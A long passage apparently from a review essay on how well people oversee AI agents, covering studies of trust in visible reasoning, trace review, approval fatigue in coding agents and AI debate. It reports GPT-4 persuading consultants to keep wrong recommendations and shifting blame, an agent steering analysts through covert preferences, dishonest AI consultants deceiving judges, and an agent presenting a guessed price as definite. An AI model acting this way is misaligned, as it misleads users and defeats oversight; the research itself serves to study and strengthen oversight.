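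*Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge* (Chen, Gao and Liang, 2025) separated the effect of seeing an AI's reasoning from the effect of seeing its answer. In the study, 752 people used Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro to help them decide whether to hire fictional job candidates. A formula based on education, experience and personality fit determined the right decisions and gave personality fit the most weight.

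For the first 20 candidates, participants and the AI saw only education and experience. For the next 20, participants also saw personality fit, and the researchers told them that the AI didn't have this information. For each candidate, participants decided first and could change their decision after seeing the AI's recommendation. Some participants saw none of the AI's reasoning, while others saw a brief or extensive version.

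| Reasoning shown | Agreement with the AI when both had the same information | Agreement when people knew more | Gain in accuracy from the extra information |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.7% | 77.3% | 18.2 points |
| Brief | 90.0% | 81.3% | 16.2 points |
| Extensive | 90.7% | 81.7% | 15.0 points |

People in every group used their extra knowledge, and their accuracy rose considerably. But those who saw the reasoning agreed with the AI more often and gained two to three points less. The length of the reasoning had little effect on how often they agreed. In the first half, agreeing more had helped slightly, because the AI was better than people at making decisions from the same two scores. Visible reasoning raised agreement in both halves, even though people had good reason to rely on the AI less in the second.

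Reading the reasoning more carefully might not have helped. The AI didn't have the personality score, so its reasoning could be sensible and still lead to the wrong decision. Participants had to remember that the score was missing while reading a coherent case based on the other information. The pump buyer would face a similar problem if they knew from a phone call that Supplier A was about to raise its prices. The effect was modest, and experts making real hiring decisions might behave differently.

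In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) showed 800 online workers pictures and descriptions of everyday situations, each with an AI's reasoning and its verdict on whether the behaviour was morally acceptable. A verdict counted as correct if it matched the majority human judgment. Some of the reasoning had a planted error, and participants said whether they noticed a factual or logical mistake.

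| Planted error | Share reporting a mistake, correct verdict | Share reporting a mistake, incorrect verdict |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4% | 27% |
| Missing step | 31% | 48% |
| Contradiction | 55% | 82% |
| Invented detail | 51% | 78% |

People reported more mistakes when the verdict was incorrect, but much of this difference may reflect their reaction to the verdict, not closer reading. The difference was 23 points even when the researchers had planted no error, compared with 17 to 27 points when they had. Some of those extra reports were reasonable, since an argument for a verdict that most people reject probably has a weak point somewhere.

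Participants' agreement with a verdict also correlated strongly (0.82) with how much they said they trusted the system. This is a problem for catching persuasive errors, which by definition incline the reader to accept the conclusion. People seem to look hardest for mistakes in reasoning when they don't want to accept its conclusion. Of the three planted errors, participants were least likely to notice a missing step.

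Park and colleagues had GPT-4 change the tone without changing the content, adding words such as "definitely" or "perhaps". Confident wording reduced the share of people who reported a mistake from 38% to 31% when the verdict was correct, and from 62% to 52% when it was incorrect. Hedged wording had almost no effect compared with neutral wording. Park and colleagues describe these percentages as averages over the three types of error, but they match the paper's other figures only if they include the reasoning without planted errors. Part of the drop may therefore come from fewer false alarms.

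Participants' agreement and stated trust hardly changed with the tone. A company that monitored oversight by asking reviewers how much they trusted the agent would probably miss the effect.

In a smaller study, the confidence expressed in a single sentence mattered more than whether the reasoning was right. Sun, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Reasoning*, had 68 people each read an AI's answers to six factual questions, with correct or flawed reasoning. Some of the reasoning ended with a sentence such as "I feel very certain about how I think about this question", and some with one expressing doubt.

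| Reasoning shown | Share of answers accepted |
|---|---|
| Correct | 94% |
| Flawed | 86% |
| With a confident sentence | 96% |
| With neither | 91% |
| With a doubtful sentence | 84% |

The gap between confidence and doubt was 12 points, while the gap between correct and flawed reasoning was eight. In their written comments, participants said they read the reasoning to check the AI's logic, and some reported losing trust when the reasoning didn't fit the answer. Their decisions suggest these checks seldom led them to reject an answer.

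However, accepting an answer with flawed reasoning isn't always a mistake. In the paper's example, the AI correctly says that Miami isn't on the American West Coast, but its reasoning places the city in California. Most readers know where Miami is and can sensibly accept the answer while ignoring the explanation. The 86% therefore doesn't measure overreliance. The effect of the confident sentence is more worrying, because that sentence gave readers no information about the question.

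### Questioning the agent

An agent can justify a suspicious step within seconds of being asked, but its reply isn't an independent check and can contain new attempts to persuade.

Walsh's *How generative AI ‘persuasion bombs’ users* describes a study in which 72 Boston Consulting Group employees used GPT-4 to analyse a fictitious company's clothing brands and recommend one for investment. The researchers recorded all 4,339 prompts and classified the persuasive tactics in the model's replies.

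When consultants questioned a recommendation, GPT-4 first gave more statistics and other information to support it. If they persisted, it apologised, complimented them and promised to be transparent, but kept the same conclusion. Further challenges brought a wider mix of appeals to its credibility, its logic and its partnership with the consultant. It sometimes admitted an error but described it as minor, or blamed the consultant for not providing the data.

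Walsh doesn't report how often the consultants accepted a wrong recommendation as a result. A model might also provide more evidence when defending a correct recommendation, so this behaviour alone doesn't show that the model was wrong. GPT-4 is now an old model. Still, the study shows why a detailed response to a challenge isn't necessarily evidence that the original answer was right.

A flattering model that gives in too easily would be no better, because it might abandon a correct exchange rate when the buyer questioned it. In either case, the buyer learns more about how the model responds to pressure than about the rate. The researchers recommend checking facts outside the chat. In the pump example, the buyer could check the rate on a central bank's website in a minute.

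### Experts who followed the agent's preferences

Some of an agent's steps are judgment calls, which no outside source can settle. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026) describes the usual assumption that experts still make these decisions when an agent does the rest of the work. Anthropic tested this in a randomised trial with 50 professional analysts, who each spent about an hour using its coding agent, Claude Code, to evaluate an advisory programme for farms in a fictional cooperative.

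Turner (2026), in *AI advice and expert judgment*, lists the five decisions they had to make:

| Decision | Options |
|---|---|
| What to measure | Crop yield per hectare, or yield relative to operating costs |
| How to compare farms | Adjust for differences in their levels, or compare their changes over time |
| Which farms to cover | All members, or only those enrolled in the programme |
| How to weight them | Equally, or by how much they produce |
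| What to recommend | Expand the programme, or end it |

For each decision, a coin flip determined which option the agent would favour, and the analysts didn't know this. According to KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), a German article on the trial, the agent had hidden instructions to argue honestly, not to falsify data, and to change its view if the data clearly pointed the other way.

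*Who's Aligned to Whom?*, by Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin, reports that the analysts chose the agent's option 86% of the time on the first four decisions, compared with 50% expected by chance. The coin flip had a smaller effect on the final recommendation, about 17 percentage points, which wasn't statistically significant. But the agent's preferences on the four earlier decisions alone correctly predicted 82% of the recommendations, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common one. An agent could therefore influence the final recommendation through the earlier decisions, even when its direct advice on that recommendation had less effect.

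The analysts remembered most of their decisions accurately, and just over half considered the recommendation more their own than the agent's. Yet when justifying their choices, 77% repeated arguments the agent had made, sometimes almost word for word, and only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer. None suspected that the agent's preferences had been set in advance. Analysts who had followed the agent every time were as confident in their recommendation as the others.

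The trial measured how much analysts deferred to the agent. It gives no detection rate for errors, because both options were defensible in every decision and there was no faulty step to find. An analyst who took the agent's advice hadn't necessarily done anything wrong. On the cost account, deferring could even be sensible, because someone who sees little difference between two reasonable options gains little by resisting a suggestion.

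The deference still matters to later readers of the analysis. A manager might take the analyst's signature to mean that a person had weighed the alternatives, when the agent had in effect chosen among them. As KIberblick observes, a review that looks only for errors won't find this deference, because the decisions contain no errors. The agent rarely explained why a competent analyst might choose the other option. In 39% of decisions, the analysts neither took a position nor asked about alternatives.

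The trial was small and used a single task with artificial data. The analysts knew the statistical methods but were new to the subject, and nearly a third had two years' experience or less. The researchers registered their analysis plan after the first 17 analysts had started. They also assigned preferences to the agent, although agents can have strong preferences without such instructions. Without assigned preferences, the agent chose the same five options in 91% of runs.

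### Judging before seeing the answer

If people tend to follow whatever the agent proposes, one remedy is to have them form their own view before they see its proposal. This is a type of cognitive forcing, which makes people think about a problem before they can rely on the AI. Other types make people wait for the answer or show it only when they ask.

In 2021, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos compared several of these designs with ordinary AI recommendations and explanations. Participants had to choose ingredients that would lower the carbohydrates in a meal. Cognitive forcing reduced overreliance compared with simply showing an explanation, but did not eliminate it. Participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most, and people who enjoy demanding thinking benefited more.

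Later experiments show that judging first isn't enough to prevent overreliance. Participants in the hiring experiment all decided independently before they saw the AI's recommendation, yet visible reasoning still made them agree with it more. The freelancers in Recchia and colleagues' main experiment also gave an estimate before seeing GPT-4's answer, and still became more confident in its mistakes. But neither experiment had a comparison group that skipped the initial judgment, so overreliance might have been worse without it.

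Anthropic's trial weakly suggests that people are less likely to follow an agent if they form an opinion first. In 77% of decisions, the agent stated its preference before the analyst had taken a position. When analysts had already taken a side and the agent disagreed, 60% still switched to its option, compared with the 86% who followed it overall. This comparison may exaggerate the benefit of forming an opinion first, because analysts who speak up first may know more or be more stubborn than those who don't.

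In the study by Sun and colleagues, participants saw the reasoning immediately, after a short delay or only if they clicked a button. Neither the delay nor the button had a significant effect, but with just 22 or 23 people in each group, the study could easily have missed a modest benefit. It also delayed or hid only the reasoning, whereas cognitive forcing usually involves holding back the answer.

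Training people to evaluate AI is another possible remedy. Bihorac describes a trial in Lahore by Ihsan Qazi and colleagues, in which 44 physicians took a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to assess its answers. They then worked through six written cases with AI advice. Physicians with accurate advice scored 84.9% on diagnostic reasoning, while those whose advice contained errors in three cases scored 73.3%. If the errors lowered scores only in those three cases, the gap there was about 23 points. All the physicians took the course, so the trial can't show whether untrained physicians would have done worse.

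In one case with a planted error, the patient's symptoms and blood test pointed to myasthenia gravis, a disease that causes muscle weakness. The AI suggested ALS instead and cited an electrical test of the muscles that was not in the case notes. A physician could have found the problem by comparing the advice with the notes, without knowing how to tell the two diseases apart.

In *Artificial intelligence and clinical reasoning*, an interview study of German trainee general practitioners, participants typically described working out possible diagnoses first and then using a language model to verify or challenge them. One said, "So I let myself be inspired, but I don't let myself be persuaded." We can't learn from interviews whether this works. The analysts in Anthropic's trial also tended to see the recommendation as their own, even though coin flips had influenced most of the choices behind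 it.

Judging first also takes more effort as the task grows. A doctor can consider a diagnosis in a few minutes, but nobody can form an independent view of a coding session with 59 actions without doing much of the work they wanted to delegate. People can still judge a few important steps first. Before opening the trace, the pump buyer could look up the exchange rate and write down €0.92 per dollar. When they reached "$104,000 = €88,400", they would have an independent figure to check it against.

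## What happens when people review the work of AI agents

Most of the experiments described so far isolated one difficulty, such as a planted mistake in a short solution or a confident tone. A person reviewing an agent's finished work faces several difficulties at once. The trace is long, the evidence comes from websites or files the reviewer hasn't read, and nobody has told them whether there is a mistake to find. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues ran three studies of people in this position, each with 12 employees of a large technology company who were already familiar with AI agents.

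### The price of an aquarium pass

In the first study, participants worked with Magentic-UI on three tasks at the same time, much as people leave an agent running while they do something else. They could edit the agent's plan, take over the browser or try again. One task was to work out how much a family of two adults and two children, aged five and two, would save on four visits to the Seattle Aquarium by buying annual passes instead of day tickets.

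Ten of the 12 completed attempts ended with a wrong answer. The most common problem, in six runs, was that the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it. Three participants noticed, but none reached the correct answer. The guess was a persuasive error for the other three because the price was plausible, the rest of the calculation was sensible, and the final saving looked as definite as one based on the actual price.

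The agent also made choices the question had left open. The aquarium's prices varied from day to day, and the three participants who noticed this disagreed about whether to use the average, the highest or the weekend price. The agent assumed the family lived outside Washington State, although state residents pay different prices. Two participants noticed that assumption, one because the agent asked about it and the other because they happened to be watching at the right moment.

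The other tasks went better. One of nine attempts to put the right pizza order into an online cart failed. The log recorded three added items and the participant believed it, but the browser had added only two. Five of ten attempts to collect all the tuna appetisers from a recipe site were wrong, mostly because the agent hadn't scrolled down to the appetiser section, whose heading was visible on the page.

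Several participants doubted what the agent was doing but decided not to check. One saw that the agent wasn't using the aquarium's official website, remarked that this defeated the point, and added, "I'm just gonna trust it." Others looked only at the final result, or opened the trace only if something in the result seemed unlikely. That saves a lot of reading and works for obvious mistakes, but readers have no reason to open the trace when an error is persuasive.

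The researchers picked tasks the agent sometimes failed, so these error rates are higher than in everyday use. They also didn't run the agent without a user for comparison, so the study can't show how much participants improved the agent's results.

### A reasonable process with a wrong result

In the second study, the researchers summarised traces of finished runs, each in one of the three designs described earlier: a flowchart of the agent's actions, a written answer with citations to screenshots, or a specification listing requirements and assumptions. Participants could also open the full trace. They had to say whether the agent's answer was correct or that there wasn't enough information to tell, which the researchers accepted as the right response for some tasks.

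| Summary | Judged correctly when the answer was wrong | Judged correctly when the answer was right | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 6.5 minutes |
| Citations | 52% | 83% | 6.5 minutes |
| Specification | 65% | 100% | 8.7 minutes |

The percentages for wrong answers correspond to 9, 12 and 15 of 23 judgments. Each design also had its own set of tasks, with only two wrong answers per set, so one unusually well-hidden error could account for much of the gap. The specification may have helped partly by making people read more. Participants went back to the original trace eight times with the specification, four times with the flowchart and twice with the citations.

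When participants accepted a wrong answer, the reason they gave most often was that the agent's process seemed reasonable. One wrote that "the steps it followed from the plan seem logical", and another that they could have followed a similar process themselves.

This error is persuasive because the agent's procedure looks right. In the pump comparison, the agent took the steps a careful buyer would have taken but carried one of them out badly. A sensible method shows that the agent understood the task, but it is little evidence that the agent read the right line of a price list. A flowchart shows the method, which may be sound, but leaves out how the agent carried out each step.

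Looking at the process did help some people. One participant caught an error by noticing that the agent had skipped a required check of whether the writer of a review had a child. An overview can expose a missing step if the reader knows it should be there, but it is much less useful for finding a step that the agent carried out badly.

The mere presence of evidence also reassured people. One participant accepted a wrong answer because the information they would have relied on was on the screen, and several others didn't open every screenshot that supported a claim. The specification had an advantage here because it could show what the agent had failed to find. One participant preferred it for this reason, and said the other two designs conveyed confidence when there wasn't really any.

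### Faster checking, but no more errors caught

The third study tested a new interface that combined the full trace with a list of requirements and assumptions, each linked to the relevant text and screenshots. A green tick, a yellow question mark or a red cross showed whether the agent had met each requirement. Twelve new participants each judged four answers with this interface and four with the ordinary trace. Half the answers were wrong. Participants had about five minutes per answer and could use the web freely. The agent ran on GPT-5, a leading model at the time.

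| Measure | Ordinary trace | New interface | Effect size (*g*) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers judged correctly | 72.9% | 77.1% | 0.18 | −0.52 to 0.94 |
| Time taken when people caught an error | 271 seconds | 230 seconds | −0.65 | −1.54 to 0.12 |
| Confidence when people missed an error, out of 7 | 3.6 | 4.8 | 0.85 | 0.01 to 1.88 |

The effect size, Hedges' *g*, compares the difference between two averages with how much individual results vary. People caught errors 41 seconds faster with the new interface, and individual times typically differed from the average by about 60 seconds, so the gain was about two-thirds of the usual variation. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one. For confidence among people who missed an error, *g* was 0.85, which means that a typical person using the new interface was more confident than about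 80% of those using the ordinary trace, if the ratings follow a bell curve.

All three estimates are rough because there were so few participants. The interval for time includes zero, so the interface may not have made people faster, and the interval for confidence only just excludes zero. The time saving also applies only to errors that people caught. Over all the answers, the new interface saved about 12 seconds.

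The paper's averages imply that participants caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers (54%) whether they used the ordinary trace or the new interface. Accuracy improved only because false alarms fell from two to none. With the new interface, participants also felt surer about the errors they missed.

The ticks may have contributed to this. The researchers wrote the annotations by hand and followed the agent's own account, so a requirement wrongly recorded as met in the trace still got a green tick. An automated version would have the same problem unless it checked the agent's claims against something else.

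People also tended to check whatever was easiest to verify, such as arithmetic or whether a screenshot matched the text, and missed errors elsewhere. One participant said they could check individual facts but not whether the agent had searched thoroughly, so they had to trust that it had.

Free use of the web may have reduced the difference between the two conditions, because many participants did the task themselves. Several said they wouldn't put in that much effort in everyday life, particularly when little was at stake. The detection rate could therefore be lower than 54% in ordinary use, where people also have less reason to suspect an error than when half the answers are wrong.

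### How developers check coding agents

For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, researchers at Microsoft interviewed 17 developers who use coding agents at work, 12 of them at Microsoft. Most had at least seven years of programming experience, and they are about as well qualified to review an agent as anyone. But they rarely watched an agent work, and most never made a point of reading its reasoning. Some instead relied on signs that something had gone wrong, such as an unusually long run.

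A lot of their effort went into preparation. They wrote standing instructions, listed things the agent must never delete, agreed on a plan with it and split the work into pieces small enough to test separately. They did this partly to make the later review easier. When the code arrived, they used four shortcuts:

| Shortcut | What it can miss |
|---|---|
| Judge the plan and assume the agent followed it | The agent departs from the plan or carries it out badly |
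| Treat passing tests as proof that the code is correct | The code breaks something that no test covers |
| Skim the changes, summaries and stated reasons | A fault lies inside code that looks normal |
| Trust the agent in unfamiliar territory | The fault is one that only a specialist would recognise |

One shortcut in reviewing an agent's work is to treat a good plan as evidence of good execution. One developer said of the agent's work between plan and result, "I don't care what it does in between." Another shortcut is to rely on tests, which misses any fault the tests don't catch. The 500 faulty software changes that Sun, Yan and colleagues built would all pass this check.

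Checking every step carefully doesn't always catch errors, because the reviewer may not know what a faulty step looks like. One developer had released a feature in Go, a programming language he hadn't known a month earlier. "I reviewed every line and they looked legit," he said, but he admitted that he was no judge of Go.

The paper describes these shortcuts as necessary adaptations, not laziness, and developers adjusted their effort to the stakes. One read and approved every line of code that other people's systems would depend on, while another let agents "run wild" on prototypes. Agents produce more code than anyone can study closely, and the developers found that code harder to understand than their own. If a developer asks for a correction, the agent may change other parts of the code and the developer then has to review everything again, which gives a tired reviewer a reason not to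 object to something minor.

Interviews can't show how many errors the shortcuts let through. The developers had also mostly given their agents small tasks, so the study offers little evidence about jobs that run for hours.

### When reviewers see only the result

People who catch few errors by reading an agent's trace could instead judge its results and tell it what is wrong with them. *The Observability Gap* (Wang and Wang, 2026) tested this with an agent that wrote code to build a three-dimensional scene of a house with two or three trees and one or two cars around it. A person commented on the finished image without seeing the code. To pass, a scene had to contain all the objects at plausible sizes, standing on the ground and not overlapping.

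They tried three levels of detail in the instructions, with ten runs for each. None of the 30 runs passed, and the agent kept alternating between two failures:

1. The agent's code checked each new object for collisions with everything in the scene, including the ground. Every tree and car touches the ground, so the code rejected every position until it ran out of time. The image showed a house with nothing around it.
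2. The person reported that objects were missing. The agent rewrote the code, and this time it left the house out of the collision checks. The trees and cars appeared, but they overlapped with the house.
3. The person reported the overlap. The agent put everything back into the collision checks, including the ground, and the trees and cars disappeared again.

Both comments were accurate. The person detected every failure but couldn't locate the cause, because missing trees and overlapping cars can each result from several faults in the code. When Wang and Wang added an instruction to leave the ground out of the collision checks, the agent produced a successful scene within three rounds in all three tests.

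The experiment shows that the agent could write the code once that instruction gave it the right information, which wasn't in the image. But the instruction contained the solution, so the experiment doesn't show that a person reading a trace would have found the fault. Wang and Wang suggest showing reviewers something in between, such as a note that the program had run out of time while placing objects. The study had only one evaluator, one kind of task and one family of models. In simpler programs, where a visible fault has one likely cause, comments on the result may be enough.

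Many people who depend on an agent's work get only the result and perhaps the code. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) examined 24 systems that automate parts of scientific research. Developers had released the code for 83% of these systems, but had released the execution traces or random seeds needed to reproduce a run for only 38%.

### When approval becomes a habit

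Coding agents often ask permission before they run a command. Users of Claude Code approve 97% of these requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). An earlier Anthropic post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, gave the figure as 93% and attributed this to "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying attention to what they approve. OpenAI reports that users of its own coding agent, Codex, similarly approve commands without fully understanding the consequences, because they are tired, lack the expertise or both (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, 2026).

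A high approval rate doesn't prove inattention, because if 97% of commands are harmless, a perfect reviewer will approve 97% of commands. The important measure is how people respond to the dangerous ones. Anthropic tested this with 1,053 paid testers using Claude Code in a practice environment. Once in each session, the text of a permission request changed to a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were taking part in a study but not what it was measuring.

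Only 143 of the testers, or 13.6%, refused the command. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Unlike the guessed youth price, these dangers weren't subtle. The command was on the screen and testers had to click to approve it, so most failures probably happened because they didn't read it properly.

People doing real work may do better. The testers weren't using their own files and had little to lose, so some may have assumed that nothing bad could happen. Those who reached 50 requests may also have worked differently from those who met the dangerous command early, which would make the decline a poor measure of fatigue. The company published these figures to support replacing manual approval with an automated check, which blocked 89% of the same commands, but it doesn't report how often the testers refused harmless ones.

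Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it proposes, compared with 3% of permission requests. Rejecting a plan doesn't necessarily mean that the user found an error, since they may just want something different. But people evidently do push back when they are asked only occasionally and about something they care about, whereas a request to run one more shell command gives them little to form an opinion about.

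Many users avoid some or all permission requests. By June 2026, about half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule approving some commands in advance, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off.

The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that new users let the agent run without individual approvals in about 20% of sessions, rising to more than 40% after roughly 750 sessions. Users also interrupt the agent more often as they gain experience, with the rate rising from about 5% to 9%. Some experienced users seem to have stopped approving every action and started stepping in when something looks wrong. That may be a better use of their attention, but it can only catch errors that look wrong.

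### Whether reviewing wears down the reviewer

Mitchell and colleagues argue that "oversight degrades the overseer" in ways that go beyond short-term fatigue. They build on what the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called the irony of automation in 1983. As a machine takes over more of the work, its operator gets less practice and loses track of what is going on. The operator then has to take over in the rare, difficult cases, which most require the skills that have faded.

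They suggest the problem can also make itself worse with AI agents. Training on approval already rewards persuasive errors, and will reward them more if raters get worse at catching them. The agent's output then becomes more fluent and easier to skim, and users scrutinise it even less.

Their paper is a position paper that relies on other people's research. It cites studies that link AI use to weaker analytical thinking and reduced vigilance, and an experiment in which people who wrote essays with a language model showed less connectivity between brain regions. None of this work directly measures how well people review an agent's output, such as whether they would spot an outdated exchange rate.

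The interviews with developers are closer to the question. One said that his understanding of code an agent had written was "very surface level", and that even changing a font size had taken him quite a while. But he would also have been unfamiliar with a colleague's code, so this doesn't show that he had become a worse programmer. The evidence that attention fades within a session is fairly direct, but the evidence for lasting loss of skill is much weaker. A proper test would measure how many errors the same people catch before and after months of working with agents.

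One objection is that people will adapt, as they learned to judge search results. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine leaves the user to evaluate a page, whereas an agent asks for authorisation partway through a plan. They also think agents are changing too quickly for people to adapt.

In the third Microsoft study, a carefully designed interface did not change how often people caught errors, and it made them more confident in the errors they missed. This gives some support to the argument that good tools are necessary but can't make up for exhaustion or missing expertise, and that explanations can increase misplaced trust. That argument is a response to the objection that better explanations and logs will solve the problem.

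Their proposed remedies include breaks, rotating people between tasks, regular practice without AI, and letting the agent finish a whole unit of work before anyone reviews it. They also suggest planting known errors in an agent's output to measure how often reviewers catch them on the job, which could also help keep reviewers alert. If one request in 1,000 is dangerous and someone answers 50 a day, a dangerous request comes up about once every 20 working days. With one planted error a day, the reviewer would have something to find every day. However, such tests are a form of workplace surveillance, and a company could use the results to evaluate staff instead of improving oversight.

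### What people add to an agent

Evidence also suggests that agents do better with people than without them. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues cite studies of three systems, Cocoa, CowPilot and Magentic-UI, in which human involvement improved on the fully autonomous agent, although the Magentic-UI improvement was measured with the simulated users described earlier. In a fourth system, Collaborative Gym, people improved the results even though communication errors occurred in 65% of cases with real users.

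People working alongside an agent can produce these gains without finding a persuasive error. They can answer its questions, supply a fact it lacks or do a difficult step themselves. They also know things that no trace contains, such as whether their family visits the aquarium at weekends. One participant in the first Microsoft study noticed that the agent had found only five of the six tuna recipes, but decided that five was enough. Others changed their minds about what they wanted once they saw the menu. Participants liked being asked questions and wanted more of them, preferably together in one interruption.

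The record is less encouraging when people mainly judge an AI's output. Vaccaro and colleagues reviewed 106 experiments in 2024 and found that people and AI together did worse, on average, than whichever of the two was better alone. A simple model shows how reviewing can make results worse. Let *w*, *d* and *f* again be the share of wrong outputs, the detection rate and the false alarm rate, and let *q* be the chance that a person who catches an error manages to put it right. Suppose, pessimistically, that anyone who rejects a correct result ends up with a wrong one. Review then increases the share of correct results only if

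*w* × *d* × *q* > (1 − *w*) × *f*.

With the ordinary trace in the third Microsoft study, *d* was 54% and *f* was about 8%, although the second figure is based on only two false alarms. If an agent is wrong 20% of the time, reviewers with these rates have to repair at least 62% of the errors they catch to break even. In the aquarium task, none of the three people who noticed the guessed price repaired it. If the agent is wrong only 10% of the time, even repairing every error they catch isn't enough, because they reject more correct results by mistake than they catch errors.

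That calculation treats all mistakes as equally bad, but they seldom are. A pump buyer who wrongly rejects a correct comparison might lose ten minutes rechecking it, while one who accepts the wrong supplier loses €2,180. If the agent is wrong 10% of the time and the buyer catches and repairs 54% of its errors, each review saves about €118 on average and takes a few minutes' reading, plus an occasional unnecessary check. A buyer who catches only 20% still saves about €44. Anthropic argues for automated approval but still recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to live systems.

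## Whether a second AI helps people find the flaw

A reviewer who doubts a step can question the agent, but the agent will then defend its own work. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) uses the term "consultancy" for a set-up in which one expert argues for one answer, and a less knowledgeable judge asks questions and decides whether to believe it. According to *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026), a person deciding whether to accept a single model's answer is in much the same position as this judge.

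Judges in consultancy experiments have more reason to be suspicious than an agent's user does, because the consultant argues for the wrong answer half the time. But both depend on one party for the evidence. The pump buyer could ask why Supplier B is cheapest and get an accurate account of every step without learning that the spreadsheet was old, because nothing prompts the agent to mention it.

In a debate, a second AI argues for the opposite answer. A simpler version for reviewing traces adds a critic that is rewarded for pointing out the weakest step. In the pump comparison, it might write, "Step three uses €0.85 to the dollar. Today's rate is €0.92, which makes Supplier A cheapest." The buyer then has one number to look up and doesn't need to know about currencies beforehand.

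A dispute can also narrow over several rounds. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* gives the example of an AI that submits a large change to a program. A second AI objects that one function returns the wrong value for a certain input. The first traces the function, the second disputes a single call to a software library, and the first cites the library's documentation. The second replies that the company runs a different version of the library, so the judge only has to check a version number.

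A critic therefore mainly helps readers recognise the fault, though it also helps them look for it by pointing to the disputed step. If it can open the agent's files, it may also find faults that the trace doesn't show. But the reader still has to decide whether the critic is right. Irving and colleagues, who proposed AI debate in 2018, assumed that lying is harder than refuting a lie.

### Early experiments with people

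The first results were discouraging. In *Two-Turn Debate Doesn’t Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) gave 16 judges up to five minutes per judgment to answer questions about long stories. The judges always saw some key quotations. For some questions, they also saw arguments for both answers, followed by rebuttals, all written by people.

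With the arguments and rebuttals, judges were right 72.2% of the time and wrong 20.7%, and abstained on the rest. Without them, judges were right 74.8% of the time and wrong 17.5%. The differences were not significant. An earlier experiment with only one round of arguments also found no benefit. Recchia and colleagues' participants who saw arguments for both answers were no more accurate than the model itself.

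In later experiments with similar questions, the judges couldn't read the story and learned about it only from the debaters, who could reveal short quotations that software had verified. In the 2023 experiment, the debaters were either people (mostly members of a university debating team) or GPT-4. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) used AI debaters and selected the most persuasive of 16 candidate arguments.

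| Experiment | Who argued | Judges' accuracy with debate | Judges' accuracy with consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues | People | 84% | 74% |
| Michael and colleagues | GPT-4 | 78% | 80% |
| Khan and colleagues | GPT-4-Turbo | 88% | 78% |

Debate's advantage was statistically significant in the first and third rows. Judges in the 2024 experiment who saw no arguments got 60% right.

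Consultancy failed mostly when the consultant was dishonest. Dishonest human consultants deceived the judge 40% of the time, and in 52% of the consultancies that ended in a wrong answer, the judge had failed to draw out the key evidence. GPT-4 was bad at deceiving judges in 2023, and they did better when it argued for the wrong answer than for the right one. A year later, Khan and colleagues found that making consultants more persuasive lowered judges' accuracy, while making debaters more persuasive raised it. Those judges were AI models, but the result suggests that consultancy gets riskier as agents get better at arguing.

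In the 2024 experiment, having an opponent improved human judges' accuracy, but letting the judges question the debaters made no difference. In 46% of the human debates that judges still got wrong, the honest side hadn't used important evidence, and in 38% the judge had missed a clear argument.

Judges in the later experiments couldn't see the story, which probably explains much of the contrast with 2022. Parrish's judges could look things up, so they had less to gain from the arguments. In the later experiments, an opponent could supply a quotation that the other side had left out, so the benefit came partly from finding evidence and doesn't show that people had become better at weighing arguments. Khan and colleagues also limit their claim to debates with verified evidence, since a debater could otherwise invent a different story. Someone reviewing an agent is between the two situations,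 because they can usually open the source files but often don't.

### When people start out with an opinion

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) tested debate on COVID-19, a topic people already had strong views about. Judges with mainstream or sceptical views assessed claims about it in 448 debates and 448 consultancies. Both groups were more accurate with debate than with consultancy. Among mainstream judges who were wrong both before and after, confidence rose by 20.0% with consultancy and 9.9% with debate.

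*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, October 2026) reports the most recent test with people. The study recruited 507 participants online and covered ten little-known developments in science and technology. About half began with a false general belief about their topic, such as that supersonic airliners never existed. Each participant chose between two specific statements, read an exchange about them and chose again. Claude Opus 4.5 played both the consultant and the debaters, who each had three turns of up to 100 words.

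| Condition | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Debate, then a question on a related point | 50.6% | 58.4% |
| Debate, then a group vote weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% |

The gains from debate and from the weighted vote were significant (both *p* = .028, meaning a change at least this large would occur less than 3% of the time if the method had no effect), but the changes in the other two rows were not. The vote combined answers that people had given independently. When real groups discussed the debate, their accuracy didn't improve further.

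The experiment had 507 participants across five conditions, but only 172 were in its main comparison. Right answers rose from 38 to 53 among the 92 people in the debate condition and fell from 41 to 39 among the 80 in consultancy. The experiment easily exceeded the 200 participants the researchers had calculated they needed to detect a medium-sized interaction between the method and people's prior beliefs. But the two groups' final scores are only nine percentage points apart, and groups of this size could easily differ by that much by chance. The better evidence for debate is the net gain of 15 right answers among the same people.

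Using people's own first answers as the baseline accounts for what they already knew, but it also makes the size of the improvement depend on where they started. With two options, guessing gives 50%, and the debate group began well below that. If reading a debate had only made people unsure enough to guess, their accuracy would still have risen towards 50%. The group's final score of 53 out of 92 isn't reliably better than guessing, and 42% still ended up with the wrong answer. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that debate weakens mistaken beliefs than that it leads people to the truth.

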